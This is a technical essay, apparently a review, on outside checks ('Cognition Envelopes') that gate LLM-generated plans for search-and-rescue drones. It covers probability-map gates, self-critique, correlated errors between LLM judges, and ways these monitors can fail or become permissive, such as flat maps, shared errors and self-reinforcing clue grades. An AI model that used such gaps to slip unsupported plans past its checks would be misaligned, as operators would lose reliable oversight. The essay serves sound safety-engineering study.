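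A third drone has 35% of its battery left, and its safety envelope reserves 20% for the flight home. A plan that would leave it with 10% breaks a hard limit, but one that would leave it with 20% does not, even if it uses the last usable charge to search a distant area when a nearby one is almost as likely to contain the person. The Notre Dame envelope has a second component for such plans, the Mission Cost Evaluator, which flags searches that use too much time or power. Calling this a "reasoning" boundary stretches the term a little, because the language model may be right about where the person is and still propose a poor use of the battery.

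Finally, suppose a three-year-old has wandered much further than small children usually do, and the language model happens to propose searching the right place. The lost-person model gives that place a low score, so the gate rejects the plan. In hindsight this is a false alarm, and the child could die because of it. But the gate measures whether the evidence supports a plan, and the evidence available at that moment doesn't support this one. A gate that accepted unsupported plans because some might be right would also accept most hallucinations.

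The Notre Dame design reduces this drawback by sending borderline plans to a human and by allowing a later check to produce a different result. As time passes, the area the child could have reached grows, and another clue may turn up nearby. The same *d* can then pass because *e* has changed.

### Checking the final decision or every stage

A designer also has to decide which outputs to check. A *black-box* check examines only the final decision. A *white-box* check also examines intermediate outputs, such as the search drone's caption and relevance grade, so it can catch a mistake before the next stage uses it.

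Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues chose a black-box check because the stages of their pipeline already contain small self-checks for consistency, and because a separate envelope for each stage would add a lot of design work and running time. The first reason is slightly at odds with their doubt that self-critique is enough for the pipeline as a whole.

Their tests give the choice some support. The pipeline correctly classified 57 of 60 clues as relevant or irrelevant, including all ten irrelevant ones. The group concluded that outside checks add little at these early stages and matter more once the pipeline chooses where to search. However, only ten clues were irrelevant, and at least one of them, an old boot in the search for the three-year-old girl, was easy to classify.

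In all three errors, the pipeline dismissed a relevant clue. A black-box check can't catch this kind of error, because a dismissed clue produces no plan for the gate to examine. As a safeguard, the group shows dismissed clues to the operator, who may review them but doesn't have to.

A black-box check can also accept a good plan made for a bad reason. The rationale for the broken glasses mentions a dirt path that GPT-4o may have invented. If the lost-person model ranks Trail-10 highly for other reasons, the gate will still accept the search. That does no harm on this flight, but the engineers won't learn about the possible error unless they read the rationale.

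### Exploration and formation flight

The definition doesn't mention missing people, and Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues sketch how it might apply to other drones. They did not build or test these versions, which they acknowledge still need deployment and validation.

In one sketch, a drone explores a place it has only partly mapped. A language model reasons about the unseen regions and proposes a path, *d*. The evidence *e* is the partial map, recent observations and the mission's constraints. *M* produces two numbers, an estimate of how much new information the path would yield and a measure of confidence that depends on how complete the map is. *G* accepts the path if the estimated gain exceeds a threshold and the confidence is high enough.

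The confidence threshold would be hard to set. Confidence is likely to be lowest where the map is emptiest, which is where an exploring drone most needs to go. A high threshold could keep the drone near areas it has already mapped.

The other sketch concerns drones flying in formation. A language model turns a user's request into a target position for each drone, and *d* is the set of these positions. The evidence is the intended formation and the drones' current positions and spacing. *M* is a geometry program that contains no language model. It measures how far the targets depart from the intended shape and checks that the drones would not be too close together or too far apart to stay connected. *G* accepts the targets if the errors are below set thresholds.

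This version is easier to specify because geometry is exact, but the check is independent only if the intended formation comes from a source other than the language model, such as an operator's menu choice. If the model infers the formation from the request and mistakes a line for a wedge, the geometry program will pass a correctly formed wedge even though the operator asked for a line.

### Whether the idea is new

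Cognition Envelopes are arguably runtime assurance under another name. Slagel and colleagues define runtime assurance as a design in which a monitor acts when it detects that the system has violated a property. Their definition does not limit the property to altitude or distance, and Zheng and colleagues explicitly include reasoning and planning in what the monitor may supervise. *GURU* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for engineering and operations that already applies the Simplex pattern above the level of a single controller, using a rules engine to decide between the learned agents and verified software.

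The closest precedent is *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026), which checks for commands that are safe for the vehicle but would ruin its mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or using too much fuel. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the software predicts the next several steps and accepts the command only if the vehicle stays safe and the mission stays possible throughout.

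They tested this in a highway simulator by inserting faulty commands, with 108 runs per method. A Simplex baseline that monitored only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and about 44% of its missions succeeded, the same as with no safeguard. With the mission check, 73% succeeded. A monitor that checked the mission rules against the present state, without predicting ahead, detected some faults but also had a 44% success rate, because it often intervened too late.

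The baseline was bound to miss these faults because it didn't have the mission's rules. The experiment still shows that engineers can extend runtime assurance from safe movement to sensible decisions without inventing a new category. It also covers a case similar to the battery one above.

Tsai and Hariri could specify their mission completely with a list of checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a fuel budget. A search team can't do that because it doesn't know where the missing person is, so the Notre Dame gate has to work with degrees of support that change as clues arrive. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. It contrasts runtime shields, which usually enforce formal constraints on a system's state, with its own gate, which guards against mistaken decisions but gives only probabilistic assurance.

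The backup is different too. Simplex depends on a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a drone can fall back on hovering or flying home. No verified program exists for deciding where a lost child is. If one did, the team would use it instead of the language model. Hovering keeps the drone safe but doesn't help find the child, so the Notre Dame system continues the current search and asks a person.

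The architecture is therefore mostly familiar, and the new part is the check on whether the evidence supports a decision. A separate name is useful if it leads designers to specify what counts as evidence and how much is enough. It could mislead people into assuming that a Cognition Envelope comes with the kind of proof Slagel and colleagues provide for controller switching.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that such a proof is hard to get because a guard checks actions against a model of the world, and its checks are no use if that model is faulty. They call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI or machine learning, even to perceive the surroundings. The geofenced aircraft meets this definition, but the search drone doesn't, because a neural network helps to label the terrain from satellite images and GPT-4o's relevance grades determine which clues change the probability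 map. If the network labels a marsh as open grass, the lost-person model may overestimate how far someone could have walked, and the gate may accept a search of ground that the person could not have reached.

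## Why the check stands outside the model

GPT-4o's grades influence the probability map, but the Notre Dame group still wants the check itself to sit outside the language model. A cheaper option would be *self-critique*, in which a model reviews its own output. The literature also calls this metacognition. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues consider it useful but insufficient, because a model reviewing its own plan can carry over the blind spots or invented premises that went into the plan. Their argument has four steps:

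1. A model that reviews its own plan uses the same process that produced the plan.
2. Its planning errors and its reviewing errors therefore tend to coincide.
3. A check built on other methods and other evidence makes different errors.
4. An outside check therefore catches errors that self-critique misses.

When a model checks its own plan, the same trained network does both jobs, so it may miss its own errors. But judging a plan can be easier than making one. A model might wrongly pick a meadow from a long list of areas, then reject it on review because nobody could have walked there in ten minutes. Only experiments can show how much a model's planning errors overlap with its checking errors.

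### Asking a model to check its own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can correct its own reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, then asked the question again with the review attached. They gave the model no outside hint about whether its answer was right.

GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on the maths problems with one wording of the review prompt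 and only half a point with another, but none of the prompts they tried raised a score above that of the first answers.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers used the answer key to end the process as soon as the model had the right answer. GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The models could often repair a wrong answer once something else had flagged it, but they were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is what a gate has to do.

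A single model doesn't always repeat its errors, though. GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of the maths problems correctly with one attempt, but 88.2% with a majority vote over nine attempts. Voting could not have helped if the model had made the same mistake every time. Three copies of the model debating their answers, also with nine responses in total, reached only 83.0%. A drone could use voting too, but the Notre Dame pipeline's low temperature setting would make the attempts more alike, and voting can't remove a mistake the model makes in most attempts.

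These results are three years old, and developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out and often revise intermediate steps before they answer. The later evidence is mixed. In the tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, intermediate reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash invent more objects in contradictory scenes and also when a needed object was missing, where the share of invented objects rose from 14.4% to 22.4%. But when the scene used different names for the objects, reasoning cut the share from 12.7% to 5.7%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model match words to objects but made it worse at recognising an impossible task. Because the reasoning mixes planning with review, the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-critique.

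Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Griot and colleagues on medical reasoning as evidence that models fail to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, GPT-5.4 became worse at declining doubtful instructions when it reasoned for longer. GPT-6 Astra's success at retrying failed robot tasks is evidence to the contrary, but Astra could see the result of each attempt, which gave it new information from outside the model. A search drone that chooses the wrong valley gets such information only after flying there.

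I therefore consider the second step of the argument partly supported. A model that reviews its own decisions makes many of the same errors in the review, but how many a 2026 model would repeat is uncertain.

### Telling a model what it got wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether three small models could correct invented objects after feedback. In a general message, they told the model that its response was inconsistent with the scene and asked for a revision. In the other message, they named the invented objects and said that the scene did not contain them. The table gives the percentage of nonexistent objects that each model mentioned in VirtualHome.

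| Model | Object added: no feedback | Object added: general | Object added: named | Contradictory scene: no feedback | Contradictory scene: general | Contradictory scene: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

A general message that they had made a mistake helped the models only modestly. Naming the objects nearly solved the problem when the instruction contained one stray item, because the model could drop that item and keep the rest of its plan. In a contradictory scene, the models should have abandoned the plan, but they still mentioned between a quarter and two-fifths of the missing objects.

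Both messages came from outside, so this experiment measures how well the models repair errors and doesn't show whether they would have found them themselves. Larger models may also respond better. Still, the result is a good reason to let a check block a plan. If the software only sends its objection back to the planner, it also needs to check the revised plan, which may still contain the invented washing machine.

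### When two models make the same mistake

Using a different language model as the check works well only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly offered ten options per question, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

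Buying the second model from a different company helps only a little. On the 71-model leaderboard, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect. If one model in an average pair was more accurate by one standard deviation, a typical spread between models, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 5 points. The most accurate models, which a designer would most want as planner and checker, therefore tend to share more of their errors.

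*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 comparison of 37 models, lists 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. A few such cases could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

How often two models fail together matters for a checker, and it depends on both how often each is wrong and how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that includes both. It divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose at least one model errs on 30 questions, both err on 10 of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. The models agree on 60% of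 their joint errors, but the combined measure is 6/30, or 20%.

A small calculation shows how shared errors reduce the value of a second checker. Suppose a planner gets a fraction *p* of its plans wrong, and a checker misjudges the same fraction, either by accepting a wrong plan or by blocking a sound one. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The probability that the planner proposes a wrong plan and the checker accepts it is

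$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 10%, the planner produces 100 wrong plans in every 1,000, and the checker sorts the plans as follows.

| Correlation *ρ* | Wrong plans accepted | Wrong plans blocked | Sound plans blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A checker whose errors are uncorrelated with the planner's cuts the number of wrong plans that go ahead by a factor of ten. At a correlation of 0.6, the factor is about 1.6. These correlations are illustrative. The 60% agreement rate can't be used as *ρ* because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

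A less accurate checker can still stop more wrong plans if its errors are unrelated to the planner's. One that misjudged 20% of plans would accept 20 wrong ones, while the more accurate checker would accept 37 if its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the planner's. But the less accurate checker would also block 180 sound plans instead of 63. For a rescue team, those extra blocks would interrupt the operator more often and delay good leads, so accuracy still matters even when the errors are independent.

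### Judges and advocates

An *LLM judge* is a language model that evaluates another model's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated such judges by marking other models' answers against the judge's own answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. This underrating suggests that a small judge on board a drone would block some sound plans from a large planner on a server because it couldn't match the planner's reasoning.

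For robots, Kim, Chen and colleagues add that language-model judges can also hallucinate, that attackers can manipulate them, and that they often rely on a complete description of what counts as safe. A judge can still be useful because it can compare a plan with loosely worded advice that no one has turned into equations, and because it is more independent than a planner checking its own plan.

In a more elaborate version from 2025, Cleland-Huang and colleagues at Notre Dame describe three "advocates", language-model agents that each review a proposed plan using their own reference documents. The safety advocate's documents include a US military standard for hazard assessment. The ethics advocate uses Red Cross codes of conduct and data-protection principles, and the regulatory advocate uses the US rules for small drones. If a plan crosses protected airspace to investigate a possible capsized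 boat, the regulatory advocate might object to the violation while the ethics advocate considers it justified by the danger to life. The safety advocate would assess hazards on the route. If the advocates can't agree, the plan goes to a human operator along with their concerns.

The separate documents give the advocates some independence, and a regulation can reveal a conflict that the planner overlooked. But the group's simulation used GPT-4o for its language reasoning, so the advocates lacked the independence that a different underlying model might have given them. They also receive the clue's relevance grade, its supposed implications and the plan from earlier stages. If the planner has mistaken a piece of red litter for the child's hat, the advocates' discussion of airspace may be sensible and the search still worthless. Cleland-Huang and colleagues don't report a separate test of the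 advocates, and the four-stage pipeline of 2026 doesn't include them.

Some designs use a language model only to write safety rules, which conventional software then enforces. This makes the enforcement independent of the model, although the rules may contain the model's mistakes.

### What an outside check still shares

The lost-person model has less in common with the planner than any of these. It works from walking speeds and terrain, so stories about lost hikers, which often mention cabins, can't lead it to invent one. Its errors typically come from a wrong last known point, a bad walking-speed estimate or a person who behaves unusually.

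Yet the check is only partly independent of the planner. Their software differs, but they share some sources of error besides the clue grades that feed into the map. Both use the same terrain model, including any mislabelled ground in it. Both also draw on published knowledge about searches, so a child who behaves unlike the children in the records could mislead both.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues did not compare their envelope with a self-critique layer for the whole pipeline. They call the envelope's advantage a hypothesis they have not yet evaluated, and they list as an open question when to use self-critique, an outside check or both. The pipeline judged clues well, but that doesn't answer the question, because the group reports no run with the pipeline's internal self-checks switched off.

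A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of the check's independence from the effect of the information it receives. If the envelope caught more impossible searches than self-critique, that might be only because the lost-person model receives the elapsed time and the task planner doesn't. Researchers could give a reviewing model the same time, map and personal profile, then have search experts judge which plans each method wrongly accepted or blocked. If the reviewing model did as well as the envelope, it might be better to give the planner more evidence in the first place.

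Huang and colleagues found something similar in a constrained writing task. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but their review prompts contained requirements that the original instructions had left unclear. With clearer instructions from the start, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Separate guardrails or a safer model

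Researchers who work on robots more generally also disagree on this question. Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that robots in the open world need guardrails separate from their foundation models. Safety training improves a model's typical behaviour, they say, but doesn't stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contain few catastrophes, so a model learns little about the failures that matter most. Engineers can verify and update a separate guardrail without retraining the robot's model.

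One proposed design uses several guardrails because a single one can't cover every danger. A filter on motor commands can prevent a collision but can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model may detect that danger but respond too slowly to prevent a collision. The design therefore has one gate that returns unsuitable plans for replanning and another that limits physical actions.

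Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, put more weight on the robot's own model. They argue that engineers cannot build a capable robot first and add safety afterwards. They say developers should, for example, collect examples of failures as well as successes, and give the robot a memory so that it recalls that a lid was loosened before it picks up the container. They treat guardrails as "a final, complementary layer".

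Sinha and colleagues also warn that dividing a robot into modules creates new risks. Two modules may represent the world differently or act at different times, and so produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. On a search drone, the planner might name an area from an old map while the gate looks up the same name on a new one. The drone would then search the wrong area even though both modules worked as designed.

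The two groups differ in emphasis, but Kim, Chen and colleagues see value in training safer models, and Sinha and colleagues accept that no training will cover every situation. Their disagreement over how much a guardrail has to understand is harder to resolve. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot able to do almost anything may need guardrails that are "safety generalists", able to recognise an equally broad range of hazards. For example, a kitchen robot's guardrail would have to recognise that uncut blueberries are dangerous for a one-year-old and that bleach and ammonia must not mix.

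A simple guardrail for the kitchen robot would miss the blueberries. One with enough common sense to catch them would probably be another foundation model, and might make the same mistakes as the robot. The search drone avoids much of this difficulty because its planner only proposes named areas, which a model of walking speeds and terrain can assess without processing language.

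## Checking a decision against a probability map

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues estimate how likely the missing person is to be in each grid cell *c* by combining the lost-person model's two factors, walking time and the attraction of nearby features.

### From walking time to a score for each area

*Reachability*, written *R*(*c*), depends on how long it would take to walk to the cell from the last known point. The software uses published walking rates and allows for slope, terrain and water. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, use speeds of 0.7 to 1.0 metres per second for an average adult on a trail and 0.4 to 0.6 off it. In an hour, that adult could cover about 2.5 to 3.6 kilometres on a trail, but only 1.4 to 2.2 kilometres off it.

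*R*(*c*) falls smoothly as the walk gets longer or harder, so a cell just beyond the expected range keeps some probability in case the person walks fast.

*Affinity*, *A*(*c*), represents the pull of the surroundings. The model covers 11 types of feature, including roads, waterways, shorelines, woodland edges, buildings and open ground. Each feature's pull weakens with distance. The software multiplies these effects together, so a trail and a stream each raise the affinity of a cell near both. A feature too far away to matter must contribute a factor of about 1, because a factor of 0 would make the cell's affinity 0.

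The estimate for a cell is the product of the two quantities:

$$p(c) = R(c)\,A(c)$$

A trail on the far side of a river with no bridge may have a high affinity, but its reachability is close to zero, so the product of the two is also close to zero.

In *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026) build a similar map, but by averaging five models drawn from records of past searches. The models cover distance from the last known location, direction towards the intended destination, distance from linear features such as roads and waterways, change in elevation, and watershed boundaries. Each has a weight of 0.2, so a cell that one model nearly rules out can still score well overall if the other four favour it.

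Multiplying the factors suits a check better, because an impossible search should fail however attractive its destination is. But one wrong factor can reduce a cell's probability to almost zero. If the river has frozen and the terrain data still treat it as a barrier, the map will show almost no chance that the person crossed it.

The planner proposes named areas, so the software has to turn cell values into a score for each area *k*. It adds up *p*(*c*) over the area, divides by *n*ₖ, the number of cells in it that nobody has searched yet, and scales the results so that all the areas together add up to 1:

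$$u(k) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c \in k} p(c), \qquad q(k) = \frac{u(k)}{\sum_j u(j)}$$

Because of the division, *q* is a probability per cell, not the probability that the person is in the area. Suppose a wood of 100 unsearched cells has a 30% chance of containing the person and a stretch of trail with 20 unsearched cells has a 10% chance. The wood is three times as likely to contain the person, but the trail scores higher, at 0.005 per cell against 0.003. Ranking areas this way is sensible for directing a drone, which can search the trail in a fraction of the time, but it would mislead an operator who reads *q* as the probability of finding the person there.

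### How clues and fruitless searches change the map

The map changes as clues are found during the search. A clue that confirms the person was at a certain spot raises the values around that spot. A clue that suggests a direction, or a link with a feature such as a stream, raises the values along the implied route. The size of the change depends on how strong and reliable the evidence is. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe these updates in words, without formulas.

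When a drone finishes an area without finding the person or a clue, the software lowers the probability there. How far it should fall depends on how often a drone would miss someone who was there. In standard search theory, if an area has probability *p* and a search would detect the person with probability *d*, a fruitless search changes *p* to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues assume that a drone over open meadow detects someone 95% of the time. If an area had a 40% chance of containing the person, a fruitless search at that detection rate would cut the chance to about 3%. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame tested cases where trees reduced detection to about 40%, and at that rate the same search would cut the chance only to 29%. Software that treated both searches as equally thorough would send drones away from wooded areas too early.

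Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame address this by weighting each look according to tree cover. A look at open ground has a weight of 1, and a look at ground entirely hidden by trees has 0.335. In one simulated run, a drone flew over the missing person at planning step 25 and detected nothing. Because the map still gave that cell some probability, a drone returned at step 28 and found the person. The same weighting would improve the Notre Dame check, which could otherwise reject a sound plan to search a wood again.

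### The gate

The gate examines a proposed area *k* with three numbers. The *percentile rank*, *r*, gives the area's position in the list of all areas sorted by score, from 1 for the top to 0 for the bottom. The *ratio to the best*, *ρ*, divides the area's score by the highest score on the map:

$$\rho = \frac{q(k)}{q(k_{\text{top}})}$$

*Normalised entropy*, *H*, measures how evenly the scores are spread over the *N* areas:

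$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_k q(k)\log q(k)$$

*H* is 0 when one area has the whole score and 1 when all the areas score the same.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues use both rank and ratio because each can mislead. If one area on the map stands out, the second-best area ranks high but may still be a very poor choice. An area far down the list may be almost as good as the top one when the map is nearly even.

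The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. Accept the plan if *r* and *ρ* both reach their accept thresholds.
2. Otherwise, alert a human if either *r* or *ρ* reaches its alert threshold.
3. Otherwise, reject the plan.

All four thresholds slide with *H*. Each has a strict value for *H* = 0 and a loose value for *H* = 1, and the software moves along a straight line between them. For example, the accept threshold for rank is

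$$r_{\text{accept}}(H) = r_{\text{strict}} + H\,(r_{\text{loose}} - r_{\text{strict}})$$

The paper gives this form but not the threshold values, so those below are invented. The example uses two maps with five areas each. The spread map has scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which give an *H* of about 0.88. The peaked map has scores of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, which give about 0.28.

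| Invented threshold | Strict (*H* = 0) | Loose (*H* = 1) | Spread map (*H* = 0.88) | Peaked map (*H* = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, rank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Accept, ratio | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Alert, rank | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Alert, ratio | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

With these thresholds, the gate treats the five areas as follows.

| Place in list | *r* | Spread map: *ρ* | Spread map: outcome | Peaked map: *ρ* | Peaked map: outcome |
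|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | accept | 1.00 | accept |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | accept | 0.04 | alert |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | alert | 0.03 | reject |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | alert | 0.02 | reject |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.13 | reject | 0.01 | reject |

The third area has the same rank on both maps. On the spread map, its ratio of 0.50 is high enough for acceptance, but its rank falls just short of 0.54, so the plan goes to a human. On the peaked map, its rank just misses the alert threshold and its ratio is far too low, so the gate rejects the plan.

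An area needs to meet only one of the alert rule's two conditions, so the second area on the peaked map reaches an operator because of its rank, even though its score is less than a twentieth of the best area's score.

That effect grows with the size of the search region. Suppose the team extends the region around the spread map by adding 95 distant areas with almost no chance of containing the person. The evidence about the original five hasn't changed, but *H* drops from 0.88 to about 0.31 because the formula now divides by the logarithm of 100 instead of 5. The fifth area moves from the bottom of the list to the top 5%, and its outcome changes from reject to alert. Even the area in fortieth place, one of the 95 added, would draw an alert. A designer could prevent this by removing areas below some minimum score before calculating rank and entropy. The designer would need to choose that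 minimum carefully, because a person who has behaved unusually may be in one of the removed areas.

### The earlier design

The group's 2025 system, CAIRN (Context-Aware Inference for Reasoning and Planning), by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, estimates which of five search strategies is most likely to find the person, rather than scoring places. The strategies are searching trails, shelters, waterways, terrain contours, or the region around the last known point.

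The beliefs start from a Bayesian network, which links variables such as weather, terrain and the type of missing person. Its tables give the probability of each variable's values when the others are known. For a small child, for example, the network may favour a region search.

When a clue supports strategy *i*, CAIRN multiplies its belief in that strategy by 1 + *γ* and rescales all five beliefs to add up to 1:

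$$P_t(s_i) = \frac{(1+\gamma)\,P_{t-1}(s_i)}{1+\gamma\,P_{t-1}(s_i)}$$

For a clue, *γ* is a weighted average of three grades: the clue's relevance, confidence that the system has identified the object correctly, and confidence in what the clue means for the search. CAIRN turns high, medium and low grades into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. In the group's worked example, relevance has a weight of one half and each confidence grade has a weight of one quarter. A red hat floating in a lake gets "high" for all three, so *γ* is 0.8.

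If waterways start at 12% and the region search at 65%, the hat raises waterways to about 20% and lowers the region search to 59%. Waterways would overtake the region search only after three such clues in a row. These small updates make CAIRN slow to react to a good clue, but they also limit the damage from a single misjudged one.

Because CAIRN averages the grades, an object that is clearly identified but barely relevant can still raise a strategy's weight. Suppose a drone has a clear view of a boot, so the identification grade is high, but the language model gives the boot low grades for relevance and meaning. *γ* is then 0.275, and CAIRN raises the weight of the matching strategy by more than a quarter before rescaling, mostly because of the identification grade. Multiplying relevance by confidence would avoid this.

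A search that finds nothing lowers belief in the strategy behind it. In this case *γ* is negative, and its size is the share of the strategy's area that the drones have covered. To keep belief from falling too early, CAIRN doesn't apply this update until coverage reaches a minimum, such as 60%. If belief in a region search started at 65%, it would stay there at 59% coverage, but an update at 60% coverage would cut it to about 43%. Operators can also reset a belief, for example if the person may have doubled back into ground the drones have already searched.

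Entropy then determines when a drone needs permission to act on a clue. Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the rule with two sets of beliefs. The last row is the normalised entropy of each set.

| Strategy | "Low entropy" | "High entropy" |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Waterways | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Trail | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Shelter | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contour | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| *H* | 0.69 | 0.99 |

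When entropy is low, a drone may act within the dominant strategy or switch to it without asking. It needs permission to leave the dominant strategy or to move between two weaker ones. When entropy is high, it may switch to any strategy whose probability is close enough to the highest, but it has to notify the operator. In the high-entropy set, only a switch to contour search would need permission.

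The low-entropy set still has an *H* of about 0.69, which is much closer to 1 than to 0. A dividing line of 0.5 would class this set as high-entropy and give the drones more freedom than the group intended. With five strategies, the leading one would need about 79% of the belief, and the others equal shares of the rest, to bring *H* down to 0.5. The newer gate has the same problem, because at an *H* of 0.69 its sliding thresholds have already moved more than two-thirds of the way from strict to loose, although the group describes this set of beliefs as a strong consensus. Starting the slide at a higher *H*, such as 0.7, would fit that description better.

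Cleland-Huang and colleagues ran CAIRN in a simulated search, with seven drones, for a girl lost near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. The drones found a doll, which supported the region search, and a pair of spectacles, which the language model dismissed. They then found the red hat at the lake. This raised belief in the waterways search, but not enough for the drones to switch on their own, so the system alerted an operator, who approved the change. The drones found the girl on the shore. The researchers had placed the relevant clues along plausible routes and set many of the probabilities by their own judgement, so this run shows the mechanism working but is little evidence of how often the entropy rule gives the right decision.

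### When the map has little to say

A long time after the last sighting, the missing person could have reached most of the region. If the terrain is also fairly uniform, all areas have similar scores. The ratio of almost any area's score to the best score is then close to 1, and *H* is also close to 1, so the accept thresholds are at their loosest.

If ten areas have scores that fall in equal steps from 0.109 to 0.091, the gate with the invented thresholds accepts a search of any of the top five, sends the other five to a human for review and rejects nothing. A slight error in the terrain data could reverse the order of the fifth and sixth areas, which score 0.101 and 0.099. If a language model picked one of the ten for a bad reason, the choice would have an even chance of passing the check.

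Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues intend the thresholds to make drones exploit the map when it shows that some areas are clearly better than others, and explore when it doesn't. This is reasonable because a map with no clearly better area gives no reason to stop a drone from following a clue, and refusing every plan would waste the battery while the drone waited for an answer. The cost check can still stop a plan that takes too long.

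They also say that looser alert thresholds bring people in more often as uncertainty rises. This is true for plans that the gate would otherwise have rejected, but the accept thresholds loosen too, so the gate accepts some plans that would otherwise have gone to the operator. On the map with ten similar areas, the strict thresholds would accept two plans and send eight to a human, while the loose ones would accept five and send five. The sliding rule therefore reduces human involvement on the map where uncertainty is highest.

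A simple fix would be to keep the accept thresholds strict at every level of *H* and loosen only the alert thresholds. Uncertainty would then lead to more reviews, but also more interruptions. If the team couldn't handle the interruptions, it could adopt CAIRN's compromise of letting the drone proceed and notifying the operator.

Entropy also can't show why a map is flat. The evidence may support many places equally, or the software may be missing an input it needs. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, a language model assigns search priorities to the cells. If the model fails twice to return a usable answer, the software gives every passable cell the same priority, producing a flat map. That is a reasonable fallback for planning, but if the Notre Dame gate used the same map, the failure would leave the check at its most permissive.

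Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest monitoring the check itself while it runs, including the quality and coverage of its evidence. If its confidence falls too low, the system would involve a person or switch to a more conservative mode. This conflicts with their sliding accept thresholds, so a designer using both would have to decide which takes priority. The designer could, for example, loosen the thresholds only when all the inputs are present and recent.

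A sharply peaked map can also fail, because *H* measures how concentrated the scores are, not whether they are right. If a witness gave the wrong location for the last sighting, the map may have a low *H* but peak over the wrong valley. The gate would then apply its strictest thresholds and reject plans to search the right one.

A flat map does limited harm to the search as a whole. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame compared drones that started with their terrain-based map to drones that started with a uniform one, using three real cases from Yosemite National Park and 30 simulated runs per configuration. In a search area of 3.8 square kilometres, drones with the terrain-based map found the person at least as often, and their advantage grew with the number of drones, but they weren't consistently faster. The drones could make up for an uninformative starting map by gathering their own observations.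 A gate has to judge a plan before the drone has flown there, so it depends much more on what the map already contains.

### When a clue supports its own plan

Because the pipeline's own clue grades feed into the map, a misjudged clue affects both the plan and the check.

In the earlier example with the peaked map, the gate rejects a search of the third area. Suppose a drone then finds a stranger's glove there, and the language model grades it as highly relevant. The update raises the area's score from 0.03 to 0.54 before the software rescales the scores. The area moves up to second place, with a rank of 0.75 and a ratio of 0.60. Because the map now has two strong candidates, *H* rises from 0.28 to 0.54 and the accept threshold for the ratio falls from 0.62 to 0.54, so the gate accepts the search.

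In this example, the mistake raises the area's score and loosens the threshold, and both changes make the plan more likely to pass. With the old threshold of 0.62, the plan would have gone to a human.

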